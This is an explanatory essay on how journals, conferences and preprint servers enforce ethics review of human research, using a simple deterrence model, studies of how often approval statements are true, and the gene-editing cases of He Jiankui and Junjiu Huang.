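# Journals and conferences as a check on research that skipped ethics review, and whether they can restrain frontier AI labs

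## How can a journal's rules reach research done in another country?

Publication gatekeeping is the power of journals, conferences and preprint servers (websites that post papers before peer review) to refuse publication, set conditions on it or withdraw it. Medical editors use it to back up a rule they cannot legally enforce, that research on people must go to an ethics committee before it starts. An editor in London can reject a manuscript from any country, whereas a ministry or court can usually punish only those within its jurisdiction. The penalty is mild, though, because the author loses only the benefits of publication, which some people who run experiments want far more than others do.

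### Ethics committees and the limits of national review

An ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, reviews research on people before it starts. The standard international account of its job is the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964, last amended in October 2024). The researcher first writes a protocol that sets out the study's aims, methods, risks and funding, and what will happen to anyone it harms. The committee then decides whether the study may begin. Its members must be independent of the researcher and the sponsor and know local conditions, and at least one must come from the general public. Once the study is running, the committee can monitor it, suspend it or withdraw approval, and the researcher may not change the protocol without asking the committee again.

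Research counts as unreviewed if it should have gone to such a committee but did not, or if the approval was forged or did not cover what the researchers did.

The Declaration is a professional code. Committees get their legal force from national rules, which don't cover all research. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) first published regulations on human research in 1974, the year Congress passed the National Research Act in response to a series of notorious abuses. In 1991 fourteen other federal departments and agencies adopted the core of these regulations. The HHS regulations apply to research that the department conducts or supports. An institution that takes part must give a written assurance that it will comply, and officials can then investigate that research and any other work the assurance covers. Institutions abroad come under the regulations only when they engage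 in research that HHS conducts or supports. The regulations don't cover a study that a foreign clinic pays for itself. They also don't cover one that an American company pays for itself unless the company has signed an assurance, though other laws may apply, such as the Food and Drug Administration's rules on human research.

National rules can sometimes apply to research done abroad, as an early gene therapy case showed. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together in a laboratory) to two people with thalassemia, a blood disease, one in Italy and the other in Israel. The review board had turned the protocol down, according to the bioethicist Arthur Caplan's *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* (2019). American rules applied even though Cline treated the patients abroad,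 because the university had signed an agreement that covered its investigators' work on people wherever they did it and whoever paid. Cline resigned as head of department and lost several grants. American officials would have had very little to take away from him if he had worked at a private clinic with private money.

The World Medical Association says that ethics committees in both the sponsoring and the host country must approve cross-border research. Someone in each country still has to enforce that requirement, and international law does not ensure that anyone will. Genome editing, for example, has no comprehensive global treaty. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* describes a mix of national statutes, funding restrictions, institutional review and "soft law", meaning standards that governments cannot directly enforce. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*,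 the legal scholar Gary Marchant (2019) notes that such standards have the advantage of not being confined to any jurisdiction, because no formal legal authority adopts them. They are hard to enforce for the same reason, and Marchant suggests that insurers, grant agencies, and journals that make compliance a condition of publication could help enforce them.

A journal can easily apply a condition of this kind to research done abroad because the editor claims no authority over the clinic or laboratory, and only sets terms for authors who want to publish. Those terms can be stricter than the law where the research was done. In Norway, ethics committees do not review certain quality-control and health-services studies. According to *Research ethics oversight in Norway*, most internationally ranked journals still insist on prior approval, and under one piece of Norwegian guidance, authors can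 ask the committee for a general statement of exemption to submit with the manuscript. A journal's rule can therefore lead researchers to contact a committee that has no need to review their study.

### Before the study, at submission and after publication

A journal can influence a study before it begins, even though its editors do not yet know the study exists. It does this by requiring trial registration, which means entering the study in a public register. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its eleven member journals would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it by the time enrolment began. Researchers who hope to publish in these journals may therefore have to comply years before they submit a paper. The current policy, in the ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, requires registration by the time the first patient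 consents and recommends the rule to all medical journals.

Registration and ethics review are separate duties, and a committee's approval does not excuse an author from registering. However, one of the 24 items that the World Health Organization (WHO) requires for a full registration covers ethics review, including its status, the date of approval and the committee's name and contact details. "Not approved" is a permitted entry, so a register does not by itself stop an unreviewed trial, but it lets other people ask about the trial while there is still time. That benefit disappears if the researcher registers at the end. The ICMJE says that registering at the time of submission serves none of its policy's purposes, which include showing ethics committees similar work. Editors may make exceptions, but the ICMJE wants these to be rare and publicly explained. The registration requirement applies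 only to studies that assign people to a health-related intervention. The ICMJE encourages registration for purely observational research but does not require it.

Journals can next check a study's ethics when the manuscript arrives. The American Medical Association asked editors to scrutinise papers for ethics as early as 1912. Under the current Declaration of Helsinki, journals should not accept reports of research that breaches its principles. Under the ICMJE's *Protection of Research Participants*, authors should seek approval from an independent local, regional or national body and be ready to show the documents. Even if a committee approved the research, editors may judge for themselves whether it was conducted appropriately, so a lax committee in one country cannot oblige an editor in another to publish.

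A journal can still retract, or formally withdraw, a paper after publishing it. The retracted paper stays publicly available with a label and a notice that gives the reason. The 2019 *Retraction Guidelines* from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an advisory body for editors, included among the grounds for retraction that a paper "reports unethical research", and Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* still lists unethical research under the 2025 revision. Editors who have credible grounds for doubt but too little information to decide can publish a notice called an expression of concern. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that once an editor is convinced a paper is seriously flawed, an uncooperative author or university is no reason to delay, and neither is an unfinished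 institutional investigation. A journal can therefore retract such a paper without waiting for a foreign university to respond.

### When the threat of refusal deters

Refusal and retraction come too late for the people who were studied. If they protect anyone, they do it by changing what the next researcher decides, and that depends on what the researcher stands to lose. An academic stands to lose scholarly credit, meaning the jobs, grants, promotion and standing that come from publishing in recognised venues. The loss is rarely total, because a researcher refused by a recognised venue can usually turn to a fallback outlet, the best place left to announce the result, such as a lesser journal, a preprint server, the press or a company blog.

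A small model makes the trade-off easier to see. It is only an illustration, and its numbers measure nothing. Let

- v be the value of publishing in a recognised venue,
- f the value of the fallback outlet,
- w the rewards that need no publication, such as profit or a patent,
- k the cost of the project,
- p the chance, as the researcher sees it beforehand, that the venue notices the missing review.

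A researcher whose project no committee would approve goes ahead if

w + (1 − p)v + pf > k

The researcher gets the reward w whether or not the venue rejects the paper. They also get v if the venue misses the problem, which happens with probability 1 − p, or the smaller f if it rejects the paper, which happens with probability p.

| Researcher | w | v | f | k | p | Expected return | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
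| Academic, careful venues | 1 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 0.8 | 1 + 2 + 1.6 = 4.6 | Stops |
| Academic, careless venues | 1 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 0.2 | 1 + 8 + 0.4 = 9.4 | Goes ahead |
| Company | 100 | 3 | 2 | 60 | 0.8 | 100 + 0.6 + 1.6 = 102.2 | Goes ahead |

If detection is certain (p = 1), the return is w + f. If detection never happens (p = 0), the return is w + v. Gatekeeping can change the decision only when the project's cost lies between those two figures. For the academic, the returns are 3 and 11 and the cost is 6, so a venue could change the decision. For the company, the returns are 102 and 103 and the cost is 60, so a venue could not.

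The model leaves out conscience and the law. It also treats publishing in the fallback outlet as the worst outcome for a researcher, which understates the risk if editors report what they find. Angelski, Fernandez and colleagues surveyed the chief editors of 103 medical journals in 2007 and got 34 replies (*The publication of ethically uncertain research*, 2012). Half of those who replied said they would notify the author's institution or funder about a study without committee approval. But 29 of the 34 had not informed a single funder of ethically uncertain work in five years, though most had written to an institution at least once. The model also covers only projects that no committee would approve. When a committee would approve a project, the researcher's best option is to apply, and my guess is that journal rules have most of their effect there, on researchers who might otherwise have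 skipped the paperwork.

The threat of rejection deters a researcher only if venues check, fallback outlets are poor, and the researcher needs the credit. The two academics in the table differ on the first condition. With their figures, the break-even point is p = (w + v − k)/(v − f) = 5/8, so anyone who puts the chance of detection below 62.5 per cent goes ahead. Since p is the researcher's own estimate, a strict rule deters little if nobody seems to apply it. *Institutional review board approval and publication of human research results* (1997) found that 48 of 102 biomedical journals required board approval, and 37 of those 48 relied on a statement in the manuscript. Ten years later, 29 of the 34 editors who answered Angelski and colleagues said they would always reject ethically uncertain work, and 27 gave deterrence as a reason, but only 13 told their reviewers to recommend rejection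 on such grounds. Two thirds of the editors never replied, so actual practice may well be worse. *Publication ethics in practice*, an editorial in the *Ghana Medical Journal* (Bonney and Donkor, 2021), adds that some journals publish without verifying that an ethics clearance is authentic.

A good fallback outlet can undo the effect of careful checking. If the first academic's p stays at 0.8 but f rises from 2 to anything above 3.75, the project becomes worthwhile again. One strict journal therefore achieves little if an almost equally respected one doesn't check for ethics review. Such journals are easy to find outside medicine. *Conservation publications and their provisions to protect research participants* examined 57 journals and found that 21 had a policy on human subjects and 13 asked for review board approval. Researchers can also announce results without a journal. The Chinese biophysicist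 He Jiankui presented the first gene-edited babies in YouTube videos and a summit talk, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019).

It is harder to establish how much researchers need the credit. Sceptics of regulation in human genetics say that private money could pay for gene editing whatever the profession thinks. Caplan replies that they misunderstand what draws researchers to such work, and proposes making professional recognition harder to get. Journals would publish a study only if its ethics review and consent documents were in a public database, conferences would require public evidence of ethics compliance before accepting a talk, and investigators who broke the rules would not be cited by name. In the model these measures lower f as well as raising p, which is sensible if Caplan is right about motives. But Caplan's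 essay includes no data on motives, and the measures don't change w. The company in the table would still proceed if every journal and conference caught it every time, and even if v and f were both zero, because 100 exceeds 60.

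## What proof of ethics approval do journals require, and who checks it?

A journal's chance of noticing a missing ethics review depends on what its editors ask to see. In the 1970s, most editors asked for no proof of approval. Large publishers now ask for a statement in the manuscript that identifies the approval, but editors rarely look at the approval itself unless somebody raises a doubt.

### From Beecher's article to the current rules

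In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthesiologist at Harvard Medical School, examined 22 studies that respected researchers had published in prestigious journals. He found ethical faults in all of them, including missing consent and added risk to participants, as *Historical Perspectives on Ethical and Regulatory Aspects of Human Participants Research* recounts. Beecher ended his article by asking editors not to publish improperly obtained data, even if it was valuable. The article appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whose editor, Ingelfinger, wrote in *The Unethical In Medical Ethics* (1975) that the journal tried to comply. Ingelfinger found that flagrant cases were rare and that an editor mostly "has to sort out the grays". One of these less clear cases was a trial of a gallstone drug in which even the patients on placebo would undergo two liver biopsies.

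In 1966, most editors did not think checking ethics was their job. In 1970 the Council of Biology Editors recommended that journals review the ethics of each paper themselves, and also ask for proof of committee approval and print it in a footnote, but few did. In December 1977, Brackbill and Hellegers sent a questionnaire to 138 core medical journals (*Ethics and Editors*, 1980). Of the 75 editors who completed it, 58 agreed that journals should refuse clearly unethical research, but only 16 required committee approval, including nine of the 58.

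The World Medical Association put a similar demand into the Declaration of Helsinki, almost certainly in the revision it adopted in Tokyo in 1975, although Angelski and colleagues date the clause to the original Declaration of 1964. *Identification of ethics committees based on authors' disclosures* (Zoccatelli, Tramèr and Elia, 2018) reports that the requirement for ethics committees first appeared in the Tokyo revision, and the clause on publication probably came with it. Under the last sentence of paragraph 36 in the 2024 text, reports of research that departs from the Declaration's principles "should not be accepted for publication". Those principles also cover consent, scientific design and registration, so the clause can apply even to a study that a committee approved. The same paragraph requires researchers to make their results public, but those who skipped review could do so only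 by posting their findings somewhere other than a journal, because editors have a duty to refuse them.

Medical editors turn to the ICMJE for day-to-day decisions, and its rule on approval is stricter in doubtful cases. If it is unclear whether a study complied with the Declaration of Helsinki, the authors must explain their reasoning and show that the ethics committee explicitly approved the doubtful part, not just the project in general. Authors should also tell the editor in the cover letter if an institution or regulator has raised concerns about how the researchers ran the study. In its January update, the ICMJE (2026) added sections on artificial intelligence and on authors' access to data, but did not list the section on research participants among its changes.

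### What an author has to submit

Under the *Research ethics* policy of Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, a manuscript reporting a study of patients must state that the appropriate committee approved the work and give the date and reference number of the approval. Cambridge University Press' *Research Publishing Ethics Guidelines for Journals* lists the required details as the committee's name, the approval number and the types of consent.

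The doctor must also state that every participant, or a legal representative, gave informed consent. If participants agreed only verbally, Elsevier asks why, which committee approved this and how the researchers recorded it. The doctor keeps the signed forms and should send them only if Elsevier asks. The ICMJE says that patients whom readers could identify must see the manuscript before they consent to publication. The author may keep the signed consent and give the journal only a written assurance that it exists, so a journal can meet the ICMJE's standard without ever holding a consent form.

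Organ transplant papers must also include a declaration that the donor or next of kin consented freely, and that no organ or tissue came from an executed prisoner or a prisoner of conscience. Elsevier also requires the source of organs used in clinical research to be traceable. An ordinary approval number would not settle these points, because a committee at the transplant hospital could approve a study of the recipients without asking where the organs came from.

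Some studies need no approval. In the United Kingdom, the national research ethics service excluded audits and service evaluations, in which a hospital measures its own care, from ethics review. COPE's *Guidance for Editors* warns that journals may wrongly reject such papers because editors misunderstand the local rules. Publishers differ on how much proof an exemption needs. Elsevier lets authors themselves explain why national law did not require approval, as long as they confirm that they protected participants' rights and privacy. If a committee waived formal approval, Cambridge requires authors to name the committee.

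An editor once asked COPE's Forum, where members discuss difficult cases, what to do with two similar studies that both lacked ethics approval. One came from a country that required approval for all research, even work on bacteria, and the other from a country that did not require it for such studies. The Forum replied that editors cannot be expected to know every country's rules. It suggested finding out whether the first study really needed approval, and asking the second study's authors for proof that theirs did not, such as a letter from their ethics committee. The journal went further by deciding to ask for either an approval or a committee's confirmation of exemption with every submission from any country.

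That policy is hard on an author whose hospital has no committee. The ICMJE's text makes no exception for them, but it accepts approval from a regional or national committee. The journal in the Forum case would also accept confirmation from "an independent committee" that the study was exempt. Either way, the author has to find a committee before the study starts.

Most submissions go no further than these statements. Editors start asking for documents when a reviewer or a colleague is worried, and COPE's *Suspected ethical problem in a submitted manuscript* (2021) sets out the steps:

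1. The editor asks the author for details, such as evidence of the approval or a copy of the consent documents.
2. If the answer is satisfactory, the editor apologises and the review continues.
3. If it is not, the editor suspends the review and sends the concerns to the author's employer or whoever is responsible for research governance there.
4. The editor contacts the institution every three to six months until it reaches a conclusion.
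5. If the institution does not answer, or answers badly, the editor refers the case to another authority, such as the body that registers doctors.

In the case of the two countries, the Forum added that an editor who finds that a study lacked the approval it needed should tell the institution or the ethics committee, not just reject the paper, because otherwise the authors may send it to another journal.

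### How many papers state approval and consent

Researchers have counted ethics statements in published papers since the 1970s. *Reporting ethical aspects in published research articles* covers one Indian psychiatry journal, and *Reporting of ethical approval and informed consent in clinical research* (Wu, Howarth and colleagues, 2019) covers five leading international nursing journals. *Adherence with reporting of ethical standards in COVID-19 human studies*, a review from the pandemic, gives the results of Wu and colleagues alongside those of a much larger count in Chinese nursing journals.

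| Sample | Published | State approval | State consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,575 articles in 69 core medical journals | 1977 | Not counted | About 25% |
| 157 studies in the *Indian Journal of Psychiatry* | 2000, 2003–2007 | 15% | 64% |
| 76 studies in the *European Journal of Anaesthesiology* | 2011 | 97% | Not counted |
| 2,041 articles in five international nursing journals | 2015–2017 | 93.7% | 87.5% |
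| 40,278 articles in 12 Chinese nursing journals | 2017 | 51.8% | 27.4% |

The table does not show a steady improvement, because the samples come from different fields and countries. The most useful comparison is between the two nursing samples, which come from roughly the same years but have widely different rates. In the Indian journal, the only one here with figures over several years, 2 of 37 studies stated approval in 2000 and 4 of 16 did in 2007. The high rates in good journals did not continue during the pandemic. The COVID-19 review found that most of the studies it examined did not report consent or committee review, whatever the journals required.

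Instructions to authors may help a little. In the 1977 sample, 35 per cent of articles mentioned consent in journals whose instructions asked for it, against 18 per cent in the other journals. The two groups of journals may also have differed in other ways.

A missing statement is also weak evidence of a missing review. Authors may have had approval and not thought to mention it, and reporting checklists did not always include it. CONSORT 2010, a widely used checklist for trials, had no item on ethics approval, according to *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*. Later extensions for particular kinds of trial added one.

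### Whether the statements are true

Few studies have checked whether statements of ethics approval are true. Anaesthesiologists had particular reason to check. *Institutional review board approval and publication of human research results* (1997) found that anaesthesiology was the only specialty in which every journal set the same ethical requirement, yet two of the field's best-known researchers later published for years using false declarations. Scott Reuben, who ran a pain clinic in Massachusetts, came under suspicion when two studies presented at his hospital's research week turned out to lack approval. In Germany, a medical association could not verify approval for 88 papers by Joachim Boldt, some of which carried only a vague sentence about a local committee. An investigation at the researcher's own institution uncovered the problem in each case.

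The *European Journal of Anaesthesiology* had to retract eight of Boldt's papers. In July 2010 its editors began asking for five details: the committee's name and address, the protocol number, the chair's name and the date of approval. Zoccatelli and colleagues, one of whom edited the journal, later tried to trace the committees for its 2011 papers. Of the 76 studies that needed approval, 74 claimed to have it, but only 34 gave all five details. The team identified the committee for 44 papers and got an answer about 36. Committees confirmed 24 approvals, about a third of the 74 claimed.

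The other fifty claims were not necessarily false. Four committees had trouble with their archives, and two in Austria cited data protection. Two French committees passed the question to their chairs, and one of them also asked for the researchers' CVs. The reply about a Polish paper came from its first author, who sent an approval for a larger study. No committee replied that it had refused a study. The exercise measured how far an outsider can verify a printed statement four years later. More detail helped, as committees confirmed approval for 15 of the 34 papers with all five items and 9 of the 40 with fewer. Authors with a real approval may also be more willing to give details.

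A tougher test is to compare the approval document with the paper. Frank, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance*, did this for the IHU-Méditerranée Infection, a research hospital in Marseille known for promoting hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19. They found 1,807 publications on human participants and had concerns about 853, of which 343 mentioned no approval. Through French freedom-of-information procedures and other requests, they obtained 23 of the 68 approvals that the 853 papers cited. These 23 covered 374 papers, most of which described work that did not match the approval. The investigators report 304 mismatches (81 per cent) in their summary but 283 (76 per cent) further on.

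One approval, number 09-022, allowed researchers to grow bacteria from stool samples that a Marseille hospital laboratory already held. It appears in 258 papers, including some on vaginal swabs, blood and urine, and Frank and colleagues conclude that it could not have covered at least 235 of them. Researchers cited another approval, for a trial of insecticide-treated clothing against body lice, in 18 unrelated studies. A third, for a survey of self-medication, was cited in a trial of hydroxychloroquine. Even a matching approval might have meant little, because government inspectors found that the institute's ethics committee consisted of six people who were close to the institute or had an interest in its research.

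These rates can't be generalized to medicine as a whole, because the investigators chose an institute that was already under suspicion and examined the approvals its papers cited most often. A report commissioned by the local university supports their finding about that institute. It found fault with all eight of the papers it examined, and journals have retracted all eight.

### Why editors rely on a declaration

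Editors could catch many mismatches of this kind by reading the approval alongside each manuscript. PLOS One's *Retraction* (2026) describes one that its editors caught after publication. The 2012 paper described a stool sample from a volunteer in Senegal and cited approval 09-022. A representative of the university's ethics committee assured the editors that the paper met ethical standards and that 09-022 was a "generic" approval. But when the editors read the documents, they found that the French approval did not mention collecting samples abroad and the Senegalese one was for diagnosing fever in patients at two clinics. They retracted the paper in April 2026, more than three years after publishing an expression of concern and almost 14 years after publishing the paper.

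In *Raising concerns on questionable ethics approvals*, Frank, Florens and colleagues (2023) called for authors to upload the ethics approval with the manuscript, which some publishers require. They argued that editors are better placed than outsiders to get documents from an ethics committee. But when they wrote to 85 journals about 456 papers from the Marseille institute, 19 replied, which suggests that editors may be reluctant. Authors could also upload a forged certificate, like the one He Jiankui had.

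Even a genuine approval document records only what a committee agreed to before the study. Brackbill and Hellegers noted that committees approved proposals without monitoring how researchers carried them out. Committees now have the right to monitor studies, but journals see none of that monitoring. An early version of COPE's *Code of Conduct* told editors to seek assurances of approval but cautioned that approval "does not guarantee that the research is ethical". Editors receive the manuscript after the study is over, so they cannot tell whether the patients understood what they signed.

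Editors therefore leave questions of conduct to the institution. Natalie Ridgway, COPE's executive officer, said in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) that editors, and sometimes publishers, judge whether a paper is credible, while institutions decide whether its authors are culpable. This arrangement is weak because the institution may be defending itself, as the university's committee arguably was in Marseille.

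Nobody inspects the journals either. COPE published a new code of conduct in 2026 that is mandatory for its members, and a subcommittee handles complaints, but Ridgway said COPE is not a regulator. The ICMJE used to keep a list of journals that claimed to follow its recommendations. It dropped the list in April 2025 because many of the journals did not comply and it could not verify their claims.

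The declaration is still useful because it puts a named author on record. If it proves false, the editor has grounds to retract the paper without first establishing whether the study harmed anyone. Publishing the approval number also lets other people check it. Frank and colleagues discovered the Marseille pattern by noticing the same approval number in paper after paper.

### Preprint servers

Preprint servers post papers within days, so their staff have less time to check ethics approval. medRxiv, the server for clinical research, has the requirements closest to a journal's. Authors must confirm that they obtained the necessary approvals and consent, name the committee that approved or exempted the study, and give a registration number for a trial. medRxiv displays these declarations with the abstract. Its screeners look for plagiarism, unscientific content and claims that could endanger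 public health.

bioRxiv, the biology server that He Jiankui approached, screens for similar problems but does not display the same set of declarations. At arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their work, moderators consider whether a paper is scholarly and in the right subject category. Authors do not have to name an ethics committee. A computer scientist who experiments on people without review can therefore post the results there without a word about ethics.

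## What did refusing He Jiankui's papers achieve?

In late 2018 He Jiankui, the biophysicist who made the first gene-edited babies, submitted a paper to *Nature*, had his publicist ask bioRxiv about a preprint, and then sent a manuscript to *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. None of them published his work. The twins were already alive, so a refusal could only affect his own career and other researchers' plans.

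### The experiment and its approval

He Jiankui's team at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to disable the CCR5 gene in embryos. HIV uses the protein from this gene to infect immune cells. The fathers had HIV, but standard sperm washing already kept them from passing it on, so the edit could at best protect the children from infection later in life. The children could also pass the edit to their descendants.

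Science's *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* dates the ethics application to 7 March 2017. The application went to the ethics committee of HarMoniCare, a women's and children's hospital in Shenzhen, and has seven signatures. When news of the experiment broke, the hospital said it suspected forgery and that the committee had never met about the project. Even genuine signatures would have meant little, because the committee's chair had once been a director of He's DNA-sequencing company.

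The first two couples discussed the consent forms with He on 10 June 2017 and agreed to take part, and six more couples joined later. The twins were born in October 2018. He's publicist, Ryan Ferrell, counted about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected what was going on. Some of them objected to He in person, but the news did not come out through them.

Chinese rules already forbade the experiment. The Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences' *Gene-edited babies* (2018) lists four sets of regulations and guidelines, issued between 2003 and 2017, that He had violated. But Caixin's *Researcher Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment* (December 2018) pointed out that the penalty for breaking such rules was unclear. If a journal's threat of refusal can make up for weak national enforcement, it should have done so here.

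### *Nature* and the trial register

According to MIT Technology Review, Stephen Quake, a Stanford scientist who had once supervised He, advised trying *Nature*, and He's team submitted the paper by about 19 November 2018. *Nature* requires authors to register a clinical trial before they submit, so on 8 November He had posted an entry in the Chinese trial register, with a description of the trial, its ethics approval and genetic data on the twins. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, commented in MIT Technology Review's *China's CRISPR babies* (2019) that He had registered "probably in order to increase publication potential". The register's rules required an entry before the first participant joined, and He was about seventeen months late.

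The register rejected the application. According to Caixin, its staff told He and a colleague on 8 November that the trial did not meet the requirements. Twenty days later, the two had still not answered questions about the ethics review, consent, study design and funding. But anyone could still read the entry online.

*Nature*'s editors at first thought the paper worth sending to reviewers, according to three people who spoke to MIT Technology Review. *Nature* would not comment. The draft that MIT Technology Review later obtained gave an editor several reasons to hesitate. Its passage on ethics was very short and relied on the words "we were told" for the claim of a comprehensive review. The authors wrote that they had registered the trial but omitted that they did so after the birth, and they gave the wrong month for the birth. They did not list the fertility doctors as authors or say who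 had funded the work. Reviewers might have noticed some of these problems, but they never reviewed the paper.

A reporter from the magazine had gone to China that October to find out whether anyone was trying to make a gene-edited baby. On 25 November the magazine's Antonio Regalado published a story based on the register entry. He Jiankui hurriedly posted a series of YouTube videos, and the Associated Press released a long report it had been preparing with his cooperation. The university said it had known nothing about the research. On 26 November *Nature* cancelled its review and, according to a person copied on some of the emails, gave the university's denial as the reason. The editors had held the paper for about a week and dropped it only after the news story appeared.

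### bioRxiv and *JAMA*

Two days later, He presented the results at a genome-editing summit in Hong Kong, while nearly two million people watched online. He disclosed that a second woman was pregnant with an edited embryo. Viewers' screenshots of the slides became the main source for scientists who wanted to examine the data.

The same day, Ferrell asked bioRxiv whether it could post the research quickly. Its editors replied that they might turn down work that described anything illegal or unethical, and that they needed 48 hours to decide. They heard nothing more from Ferrell, so bioRxiv never refused the paper, though it probably would have. One of its editors, Richard Sever, later compared posting such work to accepting a paper from Josef Mengele, the doctor who experimented on twins at Auschwitz.

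By 3 December, *JAMA* had sent a manuscript out for review, and one source told MIT Technology Review that the journal had asked He for it. Its editor, Howard Bauchner, expected embryo editing to become acceptable medicine in time, as organ transplants and IVF had. *JAMA* consulted 11 experts, about three times the usual number. One of them, the Harvard geneticist George Church, noticed that the twins might have been conceived and born at a different hospital from the one that supposedly approved the study, and worried that publication would set a precedent for papers with "less-than-ideal human-subjects approval". Church said the journal rejected the manuscript in January 2019, but MIT Technology Review also heard that the review might still be going on in some form. Bauchner declined to discuss it.

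This case therefore doesn't prove that journals reliably turn away research that skipped ethics review. *Nature* stopped because of a scandal, bioRxiv didn't have to decide, and *JAMA* has not given its reasons. *JAMA*'s apparent eagerness to see the paper also suggests that notoriety can make an editor more interested in a paper.

Around the time the news broke, *The CRISPR Journal* did publish an article in which He and colleagues proposed ethical principles for editing embryos. Futurism's *Take it Back* reports that the journal later retracted it because He had not disclosed his conflicts of interest. He plainly had a stake in those principles, since he was about to announce edited babies. The retraction removed a publication from his record, but the stated reason was nondisclosure, which would have applied even if a proper ethics committee had approved the experiment.

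### What the state did

In January 2019 Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that investigators had found a fake ethics certificate and that He had acted for "personal fame and gain". He lost his university post and the leadership of his company. At the end of the year a court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. The court also convicted two collaborators and imposed a fine of three million yuan. The trial revealed a third edited child. Two ministries banned He from reproductive medicine and further gene-editing research, according to Zhai (2023).

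The court did not publish its reasoning, so the public had only Xinhua's summary. A group of Chinese bioethicists complained about this in an article in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Chinese Bioethicists* (2020). According to the summary, the court blamed the defendants for deliberately violating regulations and medical ethics, and for using an unproven technique on patients. The summary did not mention the journals. For He, losing a paper in *Nature* was minor compared with prison and a ban on working in the field.

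### Prevention, exposure and credit

Publication rules did not prevent the births, even though He Jiankui seems to have wanted scholarly credit and so was the kind of researcher they ought to deter. MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018) reports that he thought the work could win a Nobel Prize. But the threat of refusal works only on people who expect to be refused. At a dinner before the summit, the bioethicist Alta Charo asked whether He understood the principles in two major reports on embryo editing, and he answered, "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria." If he meant it, he saw almost no chance of rejection on ethical grounds. If he didn't, he presumably thought that a signed form and a late registration would satisfy an editor, and for about a week they seem to have done so.

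The work also offered He a chance to make money. In August 2017, he asked a business consultant to look for investors in a "genetic medical tourism" company, and a year later he and John Zhang, who runs a large fertility centre in New York, discussed opening a clinic in China. A clinic's income would not have depended on publishing a paper. Charo doubted that even a formal moratorium from scientists would have stopped him, and a line in a journal's instructions to authors seems even less likely to have done so.

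The registration rule helped expose the experiment. Without it, He would have had little reason to describe the trial in a public database that November. But the rule was meant to ensure registration before enrolment, and it exposed this trial by accident, only because a reporter was searching. The news would have come out anyway, since the Associated Press already had the manuscript and had shown it to at least three American scientists, and He had at one point planned to announce the birth around 20 November.

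The wish to publish helped keep the work secret for a while. Ferrell and the laboratory staff were alarmed by that date, and at their request Quake urged He to wait until a paper was out. *Science* reports that they settled on a month or two after the summit, so that a journal article and the Associated Press story would appear together. The register entry therefore brought the announcement forward by at least a month or two. The earlier announcement still made a difference, because the public heard about the twins from a critical news story, with no *Nature* article to lend the work credibility.

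Exposure may also have prevented further births, but only because the Chinese state acted on it. Eight couples had enrolled in the trial, which the register listed as "suspended or paused" from 30 November. According to one insider, authorities seized the laboratory and its data in December. Zhang ruled out any further collaboration.

The journals did deny He credit. *He Jiankui & Humanity's Common Heritage* (Gibson, 2024) recounts that in October 2024 He was still insisting that only *Nature* or *Science* was good enough for his 2018 papers. A researcher who feels that way gets almost nothing from publishing elsewhere, so refusal deprives him of nearly all the value of publication. Refusal also kept the complete data from other scientists, and whether journals should accept that loss is a separate dispute.

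In a more recent case, *Nature* published a paper by Zilong Qiu, a Chinese neuroscientist, that did not mention that a six-year-old girl had died in 2025 after receiving the experimental gene therapy. *Science* and Retraction Watch revealed the death in July 2026, and Qiu lost his job after a government inquiry, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing*. As with He, reporters uncovered the problem and the state punished the researcher, but this time *Nature* had already published the paper.

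### Junjiu Huang's fallback outlet

He Jiankui's disdain for lesser journals was unusual. Three years earlier another Chinese scientist, Junjiu Huang of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, had published in one with great success. Huang's team was the first to report editing human embryos with CRISPR. They were trying to repair the gene behind beta thalassemia, an inherited blood disease, in abnormal embryos that IVF clinics had rejected. Unlike He, they did not try to start a pregnancy, and they destroyed the embryos soon afterwards.

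*Nature* and *Science*, the two most prestigious journals in science, both rejected *CRISPR/Cas9-mediated gene editing in human tripronuclear zygotes* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2015). MIT Technology Review reports that they did so because the work failed to follow ethics rules and the science was thin, but that the reviewers were privately shocked by how advanced it was. The reviewers first saw the paper in late 2014, and it appeared on 18 April 2015 in *Protein & Cell*, a little-known English-language journal based in Beijing. The rejections had delayed publication by a few months.

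Ten days after the paper appeared, *Protein & Cell* published an editorial, *Urgency to rein in the gene-editing technology* (Zhang, 2015), which called on scientists, funders, governments and the public to redraw the limits of gene-editing research. It was odd for the journal to publish this alongside the experiment that had made the question urgent, but it gave readers both the data and a warning.

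The article made Huang famous. Critics abroad called the experiment premature, and the dean of Harvard Medical School wondered about "deranged motivations". At the end of 2015 *Nature*, which had refused the paper, named Huang among ten people who had mattered in science that year. A Chinese profile, *The rising young scientist stars in China*, called the work a great breakthrough and its critics vindictive. Huang does not seem to have enjoyed the attention, and avoided interviews for more than three years. But anyone in the field who was watching would have learned that an author refused by *Nature* can still win recognition if the result is startling enough.

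The refusals may have had some effect before the paper came out. American biotech executives who had seen the text wrote in *Nature* calling for a halt to all embryo editing. Days later another group, including the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna, argued in *Science* that laboratory studies should continue and asked for an international meeting. The meeting took place in Washington in December 2015, and its organisers declared it "irresponsible", for the time being, to make a baby from an edited embryo. It is hard to credit the refusal with what followed, because the executives could have written much the same appeal if *Nature* had accepted the paper.

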